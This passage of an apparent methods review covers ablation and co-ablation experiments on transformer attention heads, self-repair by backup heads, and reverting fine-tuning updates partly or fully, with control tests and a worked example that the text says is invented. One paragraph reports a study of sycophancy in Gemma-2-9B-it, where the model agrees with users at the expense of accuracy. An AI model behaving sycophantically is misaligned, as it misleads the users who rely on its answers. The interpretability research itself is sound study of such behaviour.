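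The evidence is much weaker outside this circuit. In 11 of 12 tests covering four types of head, the score agreed in direction with the repair measured by holding each head, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed the four main induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and then removed ten more heads. Removing the ten chosen by the method always did more damage than removing random heads, but in three of the eight models, removing ten chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more.

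The method also depends on the experimenter choosing S correctly. Adding one unrelated head to the name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Larger groups and pairs of heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed a much larger group of heads from GPT-2 small. The prompts were 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so the model could predict the second half only by looking back at the first. Replacing the outputs of the five known induction heads with their averages reduced this ability by 60.8%. Wang had also sorted all the heads into communities by how well one head's output weights align with another's input weights. Replacing the outputs of the entire 30-head community containing those five reduced the ability by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

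Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which do very little individually, carry redundant machinery. Together they account for a further 34 points, an average of about 1.4 each, so they clearly contribute, but redundancy is only one possible explanation. The heads might make small contributions that add up, in which case removing any one of them would also have little effect. Some might instead supply the induction heads with information. Removing the 25 while leaving the five in place would help to separate these possibilities.

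Removing components in pairs gives results that are easier to interpret, if the experimenter compares the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. Removing heads 9 and 3 of layer 22 together disrupted one form of sycophancy substantially more than removing either alone, and they call these heads complementary. For other pairs, removing the second head had little further effect, which they attribute to the heads compensating for each other.

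These labels seem to be reversed. When two heads back each other up, removing one does little damage and removing both does a lot, as with the first pair. In a chain, a second removal should do little extra damage because the first has already broken the process. Little extra damage could also mean that the second head does nothing. The first pair may not be backups either, since removing two independent heads would also do more damage than removing just one. Because both heads in that pair are in layer 22 and read the same input, neither can respond to the other's removal within that layer. Any interaction between them must come from how later components use their outputs.

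### Whether joint ablation simply breaks the model

A fair objection to these tests is that removing more of a network breaks more of it, whatever the removed parts were doing. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed groups of components from small language models and found that removing the same number of random units gave similar average accuracy on five benchmarks. Without the random runs, a reader might have credited the targeted components with a special role.

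A random control set should at least have the same number of parts as the ablated set, and Wang's random sets also match the layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* has the strongest control because it matches the damage as well. It drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name-movers in depth, lost logit difference and shift in output probabilities. When these sets replaced the name-movers as S, the method found the backups with an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore grew in importance because the name-movers were missing, not because of the amount of damage.

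Another check is to test on unrelated text. Removing the name-movers with the method's eight heads changed predictions on ordinary text by 0.14 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with 0.24 for eight random heads and 0.47 for the eight AtP* heads. The AtP* heads also cut accuracy on the name task to 18%, compared with 71% for the documented backups, even though the AtP* set contained no backups. The largest drop in accuracy therefore did not identify the backups here.

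Some apparent damage comes from errors in the ablation procedure. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The correct method removes a head's output before the output matrix mixes the heads together, while the naive method zeroes the same positions in the vector after mixing, when they no longer belong to a single head. The correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057. The paper also chooses heads on one set of examples and tests them on another, which matters for pairs of heads because the largest of several thousand interactions will be large partly by chance.

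Reverting two updates should do less general damage than deleting two heads, but the restored pretrained weights can still work poorly with the remaining updates. A simple check is to test the model on tasks the pretrained model already did well. If reverting A and B pushes those scores below the pretrained level, the drop in the fine-tuned skill is hard to interpret.

### Keeping the update as well as reverting it

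Keeping only A shows whether A can produce some of the gain without the other updates. This requires one more evaluation per update and, like reverting, works best with a continuous score such as the logit difference.

The comparison also needs random sets of weight changes, as in Liao and colleagues' CLIP experiments. Those sets matched the tested update only in number of weights, but one could also match the total size of the changes. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), which fine-tunes robot-control models, compares updates after shrinking them to the same distance from the pretrained weights. The same step would show whether an update outperforms a random set because of its direction or only because it is bigger.

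A recovery of zero is harder to interpret. In one control, Liao and colleagues kept only the updates to the normalization layers and recovered none of the accuracy gain. Those updates rescale the inputs to neighboring weights, so they may matter only in combination with other updates.

An update that the model uses can show no effect both when it alone is reverted and when it alone is kept. Suppose update A works only together with update D, while update B can do the same job alone. Reverting A has no effect because B remains, and keeping only A recovers nothing because D is gone. Reverting A and B together reveals A's role.

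A null result also needs evidence that the test could have found something. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how post-training, the tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, affects how often models follow a biasing cue in the prompt. In the tuned model Tulu-3-SFT, the researchers restored the base model's weights in the heads they had linked to this behavior, and the rate went from 80% to 81–82%. As a positive control, they copied tuned weights into the base model, where the MLP weights of the first two layers alone raised the rate from 21% to 57%.

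The control shows that copying weights can change this behavior. But it copied them in the opposite direction and for different components, so it doesn't rule out compensation when the heads went back to base weights. The paper's explanation is that post-training adjusts a mechanism the base model already had, which would also make reverting those heads harmless.

Interpreting small effects also requires an estimate of noise. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks of layers in both directions between base and fine-tuned models. In one 13-billion-parameter model, the swaps changed scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Changes this small can't be used to assign a role to any block without knowing how much such scores vary by chance.

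### Reverting by degrees

Instead of reverting A completely, the experimenter can set its weights to

$$\theta_A(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{pre},A} + \alpha\,\Delta_A$$

and leave every other update in place. At α = 1 the model is intact, and at α = 0 A is fully reverted. Plotting the score against α then shows how the loss builds up.

Reverting several layers together can do harm even when reverting each one alone does not. An early sign of this came from work on image classifiers. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer at a time to the random values it had before training. In a 152-layer network with an error rate of 8.54%, resetting a single block raised the error rate to 8.74% on average. Layers that tolerated a reset individually generally did not tolerate being reset together, though the networks could tolerate resetting about half of them at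 once if the layers were grouped carefully, such as by taking every other layer.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, added the intermediate steps. They moved one module at a time along the straight line between its initial and final weights, and the error rose steadily toward the initial end. Their measure of how critical a module is combines how far back it can go with how much random noise it tolerates there:

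$$\mu = \min_{\alpha,\sigma}\ \frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta^F-\theta^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \quad\text{with average training error at most } \epsilon$$

Here σ is the size of the noise, and θ⁰ and θ^F are the module's initial and final weights. A module scores low if it works almost as well near its initial weights, even with a lot of noise. Chatterji and colleagues wanted to predict how well networks handle new data, and their measure does not distinguish a spare module from a useless one. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) applied the measure to models trained from pretrained weights, along the straight line between initial and final weights and along the checkpoints saved during training.

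*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that resetting the final layers of image classifiers to earlier checkpoints hardly affected memorized examples, and presented this as evidence that those layers did not store them. The result fits that conclusion, but resetting one layer at a time could not rule out that the final layers stored the examples and other layers held them too.

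More recent work applies the idea to language models. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) continued pretraining a model on more languages, then restored six layers at a time to the base weights. Restoring layers 5–10 (counting from zero) raised accuracy on a reading test in 28 languages by 4.1 points. The paper also interpolated the first, middle and last groups of layers separately. *TuCo* (2025) scales the contribution of fine-tuning in every layer at once, between 0.75 and 1.25 times its normal strength. Scaling all layers together can show how behavior depends on the whole update, but not whether one part compensates for another.

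### What a bend in the curve means

If A's effect is independent of everything else and the score is linear, plotting the score against α gives a straight line. Suppose instead that A writes 2α logits and a backup makes up any shortfall from 2, but can write at most 1.4. The score then stays flat as α falls from 1 to 0.3, and drops by 0.6 as α falls from 0.3 to 0. This shape suggests that something has spare capacity, but it doesn't identify what, because an update that always writes 1.4, with the total capped at 2, gives exactly the same curve.

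The lack of a bend is even weaker evidence. If a backup replaces 90% of whatever A loses at every ablation strength, the curve is still a straight line, with a tenth of the slope that A's direct effect would predict.

Real self-repair can look much like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also weakens the outputs of all three name-movers together, in steps of a quarter:

| Share of name-mover output removed | Logit difference | Size of backup heads' output, relative to intact |
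|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 |

The backups grow by almost the same amount at each step, which supports a graded response over a switch. The logit difference falls slightly faster at the start than at the end, so the curve has no flat stretch that would indicate repair. The evidence for repair is that the total loss is only 0.23, although the name-movers had been contributing about 2.5 directly. The curve is therefore most useful alongside a measurement of direct effects.

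Bends also have causes unrelated to compensation. Probability and accuracy level off near their limits. In a LoRA adapter, scaling both matrices by α scales their product by α², which curves the line, so the experimenter should scale only one. The path between two sets of weights may also cross a region where neither solution works. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) found a ridge of high loss between two trained models, and choosing the best single α did little to avoid it. In small networks trained on arithmetic, *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gradually rotated one network's weights toward the direction of another's. The network kept its original solution, then switched to the other network's within a narrow range. On a plot, such a switch could easily be mistaken for a backup reaching its limit.

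### All the tests on two updates

The results below are invented. Fine-tuning has increased the right answer's lead by 4 logits. Update A comes before update B, and the experimenter suspects that B compensates when A is ablated.

| Test | Result | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Revert A | Lead falls by 0.2 | The skill depends on A, as in a chain |
| Keep only A | 2.0 of the 4.0 logits remain | A cannot produce any of the gain |
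| Revert A, hold all later components | Lead falls by 2.0 | A is idle in the intact model |
| Revert A, hold only B | Lead falls by 2.0 | Components other than B make the repair |
| Measure what B writes before and after reverting A | Rises from 0 to 1.8 | A and B are duplicates that always write, hidden by a ceiling |
| Revert A and B | Lead falls by 2.0 | A third update can replace both |
| Revert A and a random update of B's size | Lead falls by 0.3 | Any second revert would do the same damage |
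| Revert A by quarters | B's contribution rises by 0.45 each time | B switches on only after heavy damage |

The remaining explanation is that A writes 2 logits and B replaces 90% of whatever A does not write. The first two results alone would not have ruled out most of the alternatives, including the possibility that B was active and A was the inactive backup.

If A had no function, keeping it would recover nothing, and reverting it would have no effect even with the later components held fixed. Reverting A and B together would have no more effect than reverting B alone. These results would make a role for A unlikely but wouldn't rule it out, because some untested combination of updates might still show one. They would also be less convincing for an early update, whose direct effect is near zero anyway.

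Researchers have applied only some of the tests in this table to fine-tuning updates. Several studies both revert and keep updates, including Liao and colleagues on CLIP, Perlman and colleagues on a reranker, and Ward and colleagues on reasoning adapters, but only the CLIP study compares the result with random sets of equal size. Sharma and Trivedi reverted windows of neighboring layers together but did not calculate interactions between chosen pairs. Studies have also reverted whole adapters and groups of layers by degrees. The experiments that hold later components fixed or use conditional co-ablation all intervene on heads, layers or neurons, sometimes in instruction-tuned models, and none reverts an update.

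Conditional co-ablation would be simple to adapt in principle, by reverting A and then measuring how much more each other update matters than it did before. This test would find only compensators that fine-tuning had changed. A suppressor inherited unchanged from the pretrained model has no update to revert, so finding it would still require holding components at their intact outputs.
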